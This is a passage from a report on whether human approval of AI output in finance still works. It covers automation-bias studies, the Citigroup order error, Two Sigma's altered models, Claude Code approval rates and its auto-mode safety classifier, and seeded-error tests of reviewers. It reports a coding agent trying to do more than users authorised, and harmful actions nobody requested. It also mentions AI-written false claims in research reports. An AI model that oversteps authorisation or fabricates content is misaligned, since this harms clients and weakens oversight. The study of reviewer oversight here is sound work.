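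Dell'Acqua and colleagues later ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published in 2023. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers. In another task, they had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the conclusion, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those also trained to use it.

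This experiment is the closest experimental parallel to the misread filing. The consultants had the notes in front of them, as the portfolio manager has the filing, but many still accepted a plausible wrong answer. A current model might well solve the same task, so the experiment is useful evidence of how people respond to a persuasive mistake but provides little evidence of how often they would now encounter one.

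In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and drew on earlier research of this kind to argue more broadly that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and can introduce their own biases when they override. According to Green, the policies then do harm by making it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and by shifting blame for its mistakes from the agency to the employee who approved them.

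Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. An investment firm has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but it could apply the rest. Before telling investors that its managers provide a safeguard, it would have to show that they catch errors like the misread filing.

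Later findings support Green only in part. The Joint Research Centre's participants rejected good advice and let biased advice through, as Green described. The loan officers studied by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues did correct a model's mistakes, which weakens the claim that oversight cannot work. But their success depended on what they could see and how tired they were, and a lender could not know whether it had the right conditions without testing them, which strengthens Green's case for requiring evidence.

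### Why the results differ

A reviewer who has information the model lacks is more likely to improve on it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The studies of lending and stock analysis fit this pattern fairly well.

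| Study | What did people have that the model lacked? | When did they judge? | Result compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No extra facts about the loan | Before and after seeing its rating | No significant difference |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, banking group | No extra facts about the applicant | With its grades on screen | Lower repayments |
| Chen and colleagues | A 30-minute conversation with the borrower | After reading its report | Higher estimated profit |
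| Cao and colleagues | The analysts' own research | Without seeing its forecast | Fewer extreme errors |

In the manufacturer example, a manager who reads the note about the acquisition has information that the model missed, whereas one who reads only the model's two-sentence summary has less information than the model. Giving the second manager more authority or a larger bonus would not supply the missing information.

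The table is weaker evidence than it appears that people should judge before they see the AI's answer. All of Yang and colleagues' bankers gave their own view first, so there was no comparison group that saw the model's rating first. Chen and colleagues' officers read the AI's report before they met the borrower and still added value. Judging first probably does protect a reviewer from being led by the model, but it won't help much if the reviewer uses the same facts as the model and a worse method.

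Professional experience does not clearly protect against a model's errors. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers often discounted algorithmic advice, sometimes to their detriment. The recruiters and consultants Dell'Acqua studied were also professionals, but they trusted the AI too much. The difference may arise because people resist advice that conflicts with a view they already hold and accept it when they have no view. In a hiring experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the AI's advice on which to base a choice, and they mirrored its racial bias.

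Time pressure is a plausible cause of missed errors, though the best evidence on it in finance is observational. Busy analysts in Xue and colleagues' study and tired loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study both did worse, but neither study randomized workloads. The effect of incentives is harder to assess. Both groups of bankers earned more for better decisions, and neither outperformed its model, but they did not risk blame for overruling the model, as a portfolio manager might.

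### How clients respond to AI advice

A client who connects their own AI assistant to a broker is often the only person reviewing its output, and usually knows less about investing than the professionals in these studies.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could tell good AI advice from bad. They recruited 64 people at a university and asked each to play a fictional investor with particular preferences, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. Participants told an AI adviser what their investor wanted, discussed four stocks with it and then ranked the stocks. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for those that tend to run in opposite directions.

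The average correlation was 0.11 with an adviser that did not use the investor's preferences and 0.31 with one that did. For the adviser that used them, the correlation was 0.48 when it had identified most of the preferences correctly, but −0.23 when it had not, so in those cases its advice had steered people towards unsuitable stocks.

Participants could not consistently tell these advisers apart. On a seven-point scale of emotional trust, they gave the personalised adviser 5.24 and the other one 5.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they rated the personalised one higher for the information it provided. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted one. The study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody had their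 own money at stake. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer preferences, but its users would still have trouble noticing when it misunderstood one.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found that clients partly follow AI advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and could revise the portfolio. Of the participants, 81% made changes, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount.

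About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive one had put 40 percentage points more into shares, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 points. The researchers assigned the recommendations at random, and neither was tailored to the person who saw it, so participants took more or less risk with their imagined retirement savings depending on which one they saw.

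Clients can also accept advice that is plainly against their interests. In an online experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. It was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also influenced participants, but significantly less.

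A professional's involvement can make clients trust advice more without making the advice better. In the second part of their study, Yang and colleagues gave loan recommendations to customers visiting the bank's branches. Customers followed advice labelled as coming from "a banker working with AI" more closely than advice labelled as coming from AI alone, especially on riskier loans. They followed advice about as closely when the label mentioned only the banker as when it mentioned both. A further online experiment suggested that customers felt more comfortable with a person involved but did not think the advice was more accurate.

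The extra trust left these customers better off because the advice was right more often than not, but it would have cost them money if the advice had been bad. A wealth adviser who approves a model's recommendation after a quick look may therefore reassure the client without finding out whether the client's doubts were justified.

### Remedies and their costs

Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation has worked in some lending studies, including the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias, apparently because it made evaluators rethink their first impressions.

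Explanations do not always help. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see how the model had graded each characteristic, but they did no better than participants without AI. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, adding a short rationale to the advice made no detectable difference to how closely pension savers followed it. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adjusted too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations.

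In the successful studies, evaluators could check the explanation against the details of the case and notice a contradiction. A language model's written explanation is harder to use this way because it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. A portfolio manager might still catch the error if the memo listed the figures and notes it relied on, because the missing note would be easier to spot. Nobody seems to have tested this with investment professionals.

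Another remedy makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions of this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people had to give their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a firm that adopts one will probably get complaints. The participants were members of the public making decisions about meals. A professional with a queue of trades might get around the requirement, for example by typing in a token answer.

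If the portfolio manager spent ten minutes forming a view on each of the thirty suggestions, the work would take five hours, compared with ten minutes at twenty seconds each. A firm could ask for a first judgement only on large trades, but smaller trades would then get the weaker check.

Warnings and training are cheaper, but they have a poor record. The Joint Research Centre told participants that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as often as the fair one. The consultants trained to use GPT-4 did worse on the misleading task than those who weren't. A course built around real mistakes might do better than a general introduction.

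Changing what a firm rewards can have mixed effects. In July 2024, the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied began judging its officers explicitly on the quality of the loans they approved, including how many defaulted. The information officers gathered from borrowers then contributed more to profits, and personal ties did less harm. But the officers' tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more harm.

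Reviewers may also need more freedom to disagree. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on trade credit, the practice of suppliers letting business customers pay later. All the lenders saw an automated recommendation, and half had extra discretion to depart from it. On average, those with more discretion reduced their credit risk further. The Joint Research Centre's participants had complete freedom to disagree and gained nothing from it, so discretion probably helps only people who have good information about when to use it.

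Xue and colleagues suggest that managers limit how many companies an analyst covers at once, strengthen review when the AI finds conflicting evidence, and choose software that ranks and reconciles findings instead of returning more of them. These are reasonable inferences from their results, but the researchers did not test them.

Almost all of these measures use up some of the time that AI saves. CFA Institute (2025) notes that oversight generally reduces the value a machine adds and raises costs, particularly because wrong output often looks plausible. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the size of the decision. A 30-minute conversation is worthwhile for the Chinese lender because each loan is worth several hundred thousand yuan. Likewise, an hour of an analyst's time is little to spend on a $12 million sale, but too much for each of a wealth adviser's routine orders.

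## What has happened when people approved trades and actions at work?

In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warnings and released an order thousands of times too large. At the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, an employee altered the models that chose the trades, a change that would be hard to spot in any single order. Neither case involved a language model, but the public record of both is unusually detailed because regulators investigated them. Evidence on how people respond to an AI agent's requests comes mainly from software development, where users of one coding agent approve 97% of its requests.

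### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company needed to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool that would have helped to build the order was unavailable, so the trader entered it by hand. The trader typed 58 million into the order management system's box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for the order's value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

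The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally showed its value. The price feed behind that field was down and the system had used a price of −1, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader saw the number they expected and clicked "Execute", although other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible at a time. Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling down to read them. One soft block should have flagged any order with a total value above $100 million. Without a price, the software could not calculate that value, so the warning at the bottom of the list showed only that the value could not be found.

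Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA. The other $189 billion (the PRA says $196 billion) went to an algorithm that sells large orders in pieces over the day. The London desk had no hard block on an order's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on the value of each company's shares in an order. The trader had meant to sell an average of about $166,000 per company.

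Two teams were supposed to catch such mistakes in real time. One was on leave, and the colleague covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order. At 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's work in a separate risk system, the trader saw a position of $800 million that would gain if prices fell, and it was growing quickly. They had expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10:30, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Some European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

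The approval screen in this case had weaknesses that would matter just as much if an AI had prepared the order. The field the trader checked only repeated the number they had typed, so it could not expose the mistake. An approval screen that copied the dollar value from a model's memo would have the same flaw. If the price is missing, the software should refuse to release the order. The case is not evidence of automation bias towards AI, because the trader was not reviewing a recommendation from a model or from anyone else.

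The trader recognised the error in the risk system because they already knew roughly what the figure should be. A portfolio manager who takes the quantity from a model has no figure of their own to compare it with, and could look at an order for 210,000 shares without noticing that it should be 120,000.

Citigroup also had earlier warnings. In August 2020, its internal auditors found that managers of European share trading were not checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. That November, a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent orders with limits that should not have applied. The loss was minor. The trader said the same pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data.

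### Two Sigma's altered models

An approval screen can show an order accurately without showing that someone has changed the model behind it. Two Sigma, a US hedge fund manager that trades using quantitative models, settled SEC charges over such changes in January 2025. According to the SEC's announcement, reproduced by the financial news site Mondo Visione, employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in some models could hurt clients' returns, but Two Sigma did not address them until August 2023. Employees had also warned senior management about access to the models, according to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, by the law firm Carlton Fields.

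Between 2021 and 2023, one Two Sigma employee made dozens of unauthorised changes to the parameters, the adjustable numbers that control how a model behaves, of 14 models that were trading clients' money. The employee, or people who reported to the employee, had developed all 14. Some clients lost about $165 million in total, while others gained more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

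Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the former employee in September 2025, including wire fraud and securities fraud. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that the employee made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered them. The SEC's case against the firm concerned its failure to adopt procedures that addressed the known weaknesses and to supervise the employee, and did not depend on the criminal allegations.

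The CFA Institute post warns about authority drifting from staff to systems and treats the case as an example. The case fits that description only loosely, because a person changed the models without permission, through a weakness that colleagues had reported, and the models did not gain autonomy. The post also says that the changes went on for nearly four years, but the SEC places them between 2021 and 2023. The delay in fixing the weaknesses lasted more than four years.

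Requiring a person to approve each trade would probably not have solved the problem. Suppose an investment committee approves a rule under which the system suggests selling a company's shares when its customers take more than 75 days to pay, and an employee then lowers the threshold to 55. The manufacturer's customers take 60 days once the acquired company's bills are removed, so the system would suggest selling under the altered rule even if it had read the filing correctly. The portfolio manager would see an order with the right security, a sensible price and an accurate payment figure, but nothing on the screen would show that the committee had never agreed to the 55-day threshold.

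Profits would not necessarily reveal the change either. At Two Sigma, the gains were more than twice the losses, so the combined result looked like an improvement. A more reliable safeguard is to require a second person to approve any change to a live model, and to have the order management system reject orders from unapproved versions.

Trading limits need the same protection as models, because even a well-designed hard block is of little use if the people it restrains can raise the limit. The PRA found that Citigroup's traders changed the maximum order value in an automated price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval.

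### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

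A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 would cause damage. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one of the damaging ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were damaging.

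Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous permission request. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

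Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the software's would have made almost no difference.

The testers had less reason to be careful than professionals working on their own systems. They knew someone was evaluating them, but the code was not theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in a favourable comparison, because it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In an earlier post, it reported less favourable results. The software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user authorised. In the same post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for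 someone who reviews every action carefully, and said it was no replacement for such review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Actions that could cause serious harm and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the sessions, and the percentages apply only to flagged ones.

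When the coding agent Claude Code presented a plan of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them had probably found no mistake and wanted a different approach, but they were still exercising judgement, which is what an approval commitment is supposed to secure. A plan gives a user a few substantial choices, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen and interrupt the work. An investment firm might therefore get more thought from a portfolio manager by asking whether the case for selling is sound before presenting an order with the quantity filled in.

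Many users of Claude Code also reduce the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users often adopted these forms of standing permission without the tight limits that would make them safe.

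Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent as well as how much. An earlier Anthropic study found that people new to Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). That may be sensible for code, where a user can watch the work and stop it halfway, but it is less useful for a trade that takes two seconds.

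### Does trading resemble coding?

Like people who supervise coding agents, a portfolio manager with thirty suggestions or a wealth adviser with 2,400 orders faces a long series of requests from software that is usually right. Clicking "approve" is quicker than checking a request, which means stopping other work. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is therefore a reason to worry about the last orders in a queue, although traders may tire at a different rate.

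Other differences could make investment professionals more careful than programmers. They have legal duties to clients, their pay may depend on the results, and they cannot undo a trade the way a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. The Citigroup trader had these reasons to be careful too, but one case doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

Errors in an investment recommendation are probably harder to find than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. There, the danger was visible in the command itself, but nothing in the order to sell the manufacturer's shares looks wrong. If people miss most of the visibly dangerous commands, there is little reason to expect a quick glance to catch a hidden error.

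Feedback is also slower and less reliable in investing. A programmer who approves a bad command may find out within minutes because the program stops working. If the fund sells the manufacturer's shares by mistake and the price falls the next month for an unrelated reason, the manager will seem to have made a good decision and may then trust the model more.

Replacing the reviewer with software, as Anthropic has done for many coding tasks, would solve only part of the problem in investing. Software can recognise a command that deletes a database and check that an order matches what a manager authorised. But a test for whether selling a company is wise is much harder to write, and a second model may make the same errors as the first.

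The most useful figures would be from trading, showing how often clients reject or change the orders an AI assistant prepares. Brokers such as Scalable Capital, which require clients to confirm each of these orders, could report those figures. Readers would still need to compare the rejection rate with how many orders should have been rejected.

### What practitioners told the Bank of England

*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, February 2026) reported on talks between the Bank of England and financial firms. The Bank's own account is milder: its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, records that the concept of a human in the loop was "challenged by the rise of agentic AI". Several participants wanted firms to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole AI system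 can do. They also doubted that firms could keep validating models by understanding exactly how each input leads to an output.

The Bank and the FCA also chair the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of practitioners, technology companies and academics. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for 9 February record members' view that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and move them from back-office work to dealing with markets. One member thought errors could become hard to detect as use grows, and that firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time instead of only its output. Such monitoring would help with an agent that never opened the note about the acquisition, because it could record which parts of the filing the agent had read.

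Members also said that firms have limited control over the changes, often made at short notice, that outside suppliers make to their AI. A firm could therefore have a problem like Two Sigma's without any misconduct. If the supplier replaces the language model overnight, the portfolio manager may approve the next morning's recommendations without knowing that a different model produced them.

In October 2025, members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium expressed concern about relying too heavily on language models to summarise documents or research without human accountability, according to the minutes of that meeting. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that members still described human review as a widely used safeguard but said it might not be practical everywhere. As an alternative, they suggested exercises that simulate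 failures, including tests of how a system responds to unexpected data.

These remarks indicate what people in the industry expect, but they are weak evidence that human review has already failed. The records contain no error rates and no specific case in which a reviewer missed a mistake. Banks that want to automate more work also have a commercial reason to call human approval impractical. Most of the financial firms involved were banks, insurers and payment companies, so their experience may differ from that of an asset manager with a few large trades to review.

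### Errors that passed review

There are few public cases of a named financial firm whose reviewers missed an error in AI-written research or advice. In one possible case, the Chinese broker Founder Securities published a property market report in June 2026 that described a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on 7 June 2026. No such meeting took place that day. The newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) found that the wording matched the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024 (*AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理*, 2026).

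Two analysts had signed the report. People in the industry suspected that an AI tool had picked up text with the wrong date and that nobody had checked it. The cause is unconfirmed, and a person could have made the same mistake by copying from an unreliable website. A reviewer could have found the error by looking up the meeting on the government's website. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told the newspaper that brokers should link every policy and figure to its original source and require a person to check critical details such as policy dates.

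The problem seems to extend beyond one broker. In October 2026, the Securities Association of China, the brokers' industry body, reported that a few analysts, whom it did not name, had used false, unchecked AI content in public, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体's *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容*). It also found that brokers had generally set no limits on how analysts could use AI in research, and recommended that brokers forbid analysts from using unchecked AI-generated data or conclusions.

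In a related case, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that contained false claims about several organisations, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. One passage described the Swiss bank UBS as using AI agents across investment advice, risk management and compliance. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, identified several passages as AI inventions, and the *Financial Times* verified its findings. An investor who relied on the report to learn how wealth managers use AI would have been misled.

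Surveys suggest that such errors are more common than the public cases indicate. The software company Macabacus asked its users in banking, private equity and other financial work whether an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% believed one had. The title overstates the finding, because some of those errors may never have left the firm. Many respondents were also guessing, since 46% of those who believed an error had got through chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed".

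Macabacus sells tools for producing and checking financial documents, so it benefits if firms worry about errors. In its survey, 85% of respondents said they spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, which suggests that lack of time is not the only problem. Senior staff, who usually do the final review, were less likely than junior staff to say that AI had made them more confident in the work. The survey did not measure how many errors the checks caught or how serious the remaining ones were.

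Firms have reason not to publicise a failed review, because doing so could damage their reputation, invite claims from clients and give a regulator evidence that they broke their approval commitment. In many cases the firm may not know that anything went wrong. If the fund sold 120,000 of the manufacturer's shares by mistake and the price then rose by 10%, it would miss a gain of $1.2 million. That is 0.15% of an $800 million fund, which investors would be unlikely to notice in a quarterly return. Even if the manager later found the note about the acquisition, the firm might record the sale as an ordinary error of judgement and never mention the model.

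The cases that become public are therefore unrepresentative. Citigroup's error coincided with a fall in share prices across Europe, Two Sigma's error cost some clients $165 million, and anyone could check the date in Founder's report. A private memo that led a fund to sell a sound company would leave no comparable public evidence.

One suggestion at the consortium's June meeting was to standardise AI incident reports so that firms could learn from each other's failures. For approval commitments, the reports would have to include whether a person approved the output, what information they saw and how long they spent on it. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewer missed a mistake or never had a realistic chance to find it.

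## How can a firm test whether its reviewers still decide?

A firm can estimate how many bad recommendations get past its reviewers with a simple formula:

Wrong recommendations that pass review = number of recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations a month, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Reviewers then miss four of the ten wrong recommendations each month. Here, a recommendation is wrong if a competent analyst with the filing and enough time would have changed it, whether or not the trade lost money.

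An approval log gives the firm the number of recommendations, but not how many were wrong or what share of the errors reviewers caught.

### Why the override rate misleads

A firm can also use the log to calculate the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. The override rate alone is a poor guide, though, because very different combinations of model and reviewer can produce the same rate. The table shows three firms, each with 200 recommendations a month.

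| Firm | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Sound advice rejected | Override rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, perfect reviewer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor model, careless reviewer | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2% | 16 |
| Average model, fussy reviewer | 10 | 6 | 19 | 12.5% | 4 |

The perfect reviewer and the careless one have the same override rate, but the careless one catches only a fifth of the errors, so 8% of all recommendations are errors that this reviewer lets through. The fussy reviewer looks the most vigilant, but 19 of their 25 overrides discard sound advice. Changes in the override rate over time are also ambiguous. If the rate falls from 6% to 2%, the supplier may have improved the model, or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

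The override rate is more useful when a firm compares it with a separate estimate of how often the model is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI in software security, proposes this comparison. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers override only 2% of its recommendations, at least 8% of its recommendations are errors that reviewers accepted. An override rate above the error rate does not show that reviewers catch the errors, because they may be rejecting correct recommendations.

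A firm can also examine the reasons reviewers give. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends considering it alongside the reasons for rejection, the time spent and a close reading of individual cases. A reason that refers to specific material, such as "The note on page 40 explains the increase", is better evidence of judgement than "not keen on this sector".

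### Planting errors

A firm can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch with a seeded-error test, which involves planting known mistakes in the material under review and counting how many they find. If they catch 18 of 30, the estimate is 60%. But 30 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 42% to 75%. With ten wrong recommendations a month, reviewers would miss about 2.5 to 6 a month on average.

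The firm would need to plant about 370 errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side. A test with 30 can show that reviewers miss many errors, but not whether the share they catch has fallen from 60% last year to 50%. It is even less useful for ranking individuals. If ten managers each see three planted errors, one who normally catches half has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The firm must also count how often reviewers reject sound recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

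*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports a test of this kind on short briefs that gave three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin. The planted errors included figures from the wrong period, transposed digits and another company's numbers. The reviewers were AI models, not people, and they could check up to nine lines of the companies' accounts. In one part of the test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

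People might react less sharply than the AI reviewer did, because its prompt stated the cost of each check and each missed error. Still, a firm should be careful about telling staff that a model is 97% accurate, especially if the figure comes from the supplier's tests on other work.

Catch rates also depend on the type of error. Lijo's reviewers caught another company's figure 89% of the time, but the other types only 44% to 67% of the time. Suppose an investment firm plants 15 wrong figures and 15 hidden errors like the misread acquisition, and its reviewers catch 14 of the wrong figures but only 4 of the hidden errors. They have caught 18 of 30 overall, and at that rate four of the model's ten monthly errors would pass. But if eight of those ten are hidden, about six will pass. The firm should therefore report a separate catch rate for each type. Hidden errors take more work to plant, but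 a tester can often make one by deleting from a sound memo the caveat that changes its conclusion.

A firm can also test whether reviewers challenge a model's work less often than a colleague's. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. An investment firm could send the same flawed memo to two groups of analysts, tell one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that the model did, and compare how many in each group object.

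### Protecting clients and keeping the test realistic

A planted error must never become a trade or reach a client. The safest method is a replay, in which reviewers work through invented memos on a copy of the order management system. But they know it is an exercise, so they will probably check more carefully than usual.

To test how reviewers ordinarily behave, the firm must put the false memo in the live queue. The order management system then needs a hard block that identifies the test order by a code hidden from the reviewer and stops it after approval but before release. The tester should tell the reviewer soon afterwards, because a manager who thinks the fund has just raised $12 million may spend it. Someone must also remove the memo from the firm's research files so nobody relies on it later.

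*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to document how they sample decisions and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Firms can tell staff that tests happen without telling them when.

Keeping the timing secret is difficult, as US airports have found. In *Aviation Security* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared tests in which undercover staff tried to carry fake weapons or explosives through checkpoints. Screeners detected more of these items when local airport staff ran the tests than when headquarters staff did. At one airport, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because officials always used the same bag. At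 another, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during the test.

Because word spreads quickly, a separate inspection team warned the airport's security director only just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. An investment firm could similarly have someone outside the trading desk write the memos, and could test every desk on the same day.

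Staff may also learn what a planted error looks like. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted pictures, but 34% of a sample rated by 51 screeners contained visible flaws or implausible scenes. A screener who looks for badly inserted guns could score well and miss a real one. An analyst could likewise learn to spot planted memos by slight differences in formatting.

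Even realistic tests can train people too narrowly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens full of letters for rare targets. Adding screens with planted targets helped them find more of the real ones. In one version, students looked for both a T and an O, but the researchers planted only one of them. Students got better at finding the planted letter but not the other. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading accounts, but the result suggests that a firm that plants only wrong figures may improve how well reviewers check figures without helping them find hidden errors. The firm should vary the types of error it plants and keep some types in reserve for later tests.

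Planting too many errors can inflate the catch rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people missed more targets when only 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. If one in twenty of a firm's 200 monthly recommendations is already wrong, adding 30 planted errors raises that to about one in six, and reviewers may become more alert than usual. Spreading the 30 over six months is more realistic but delays the result. The firm should also vary where in the queue the errors appear, since reviewers' early impressions of a model may affect their later checks. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment, designed partly to test for this effect, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports.

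### What other measures can and cannot reveal

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but not how many mistakes the model makes or how much it influences the reviewers. Other measures fill some of these gaps.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the filing | Whether a longer review involved any thought |
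| A view recorded before the AI's answer appears | How far the answer moves the reviewer | Whether the reviewer or the model was right |
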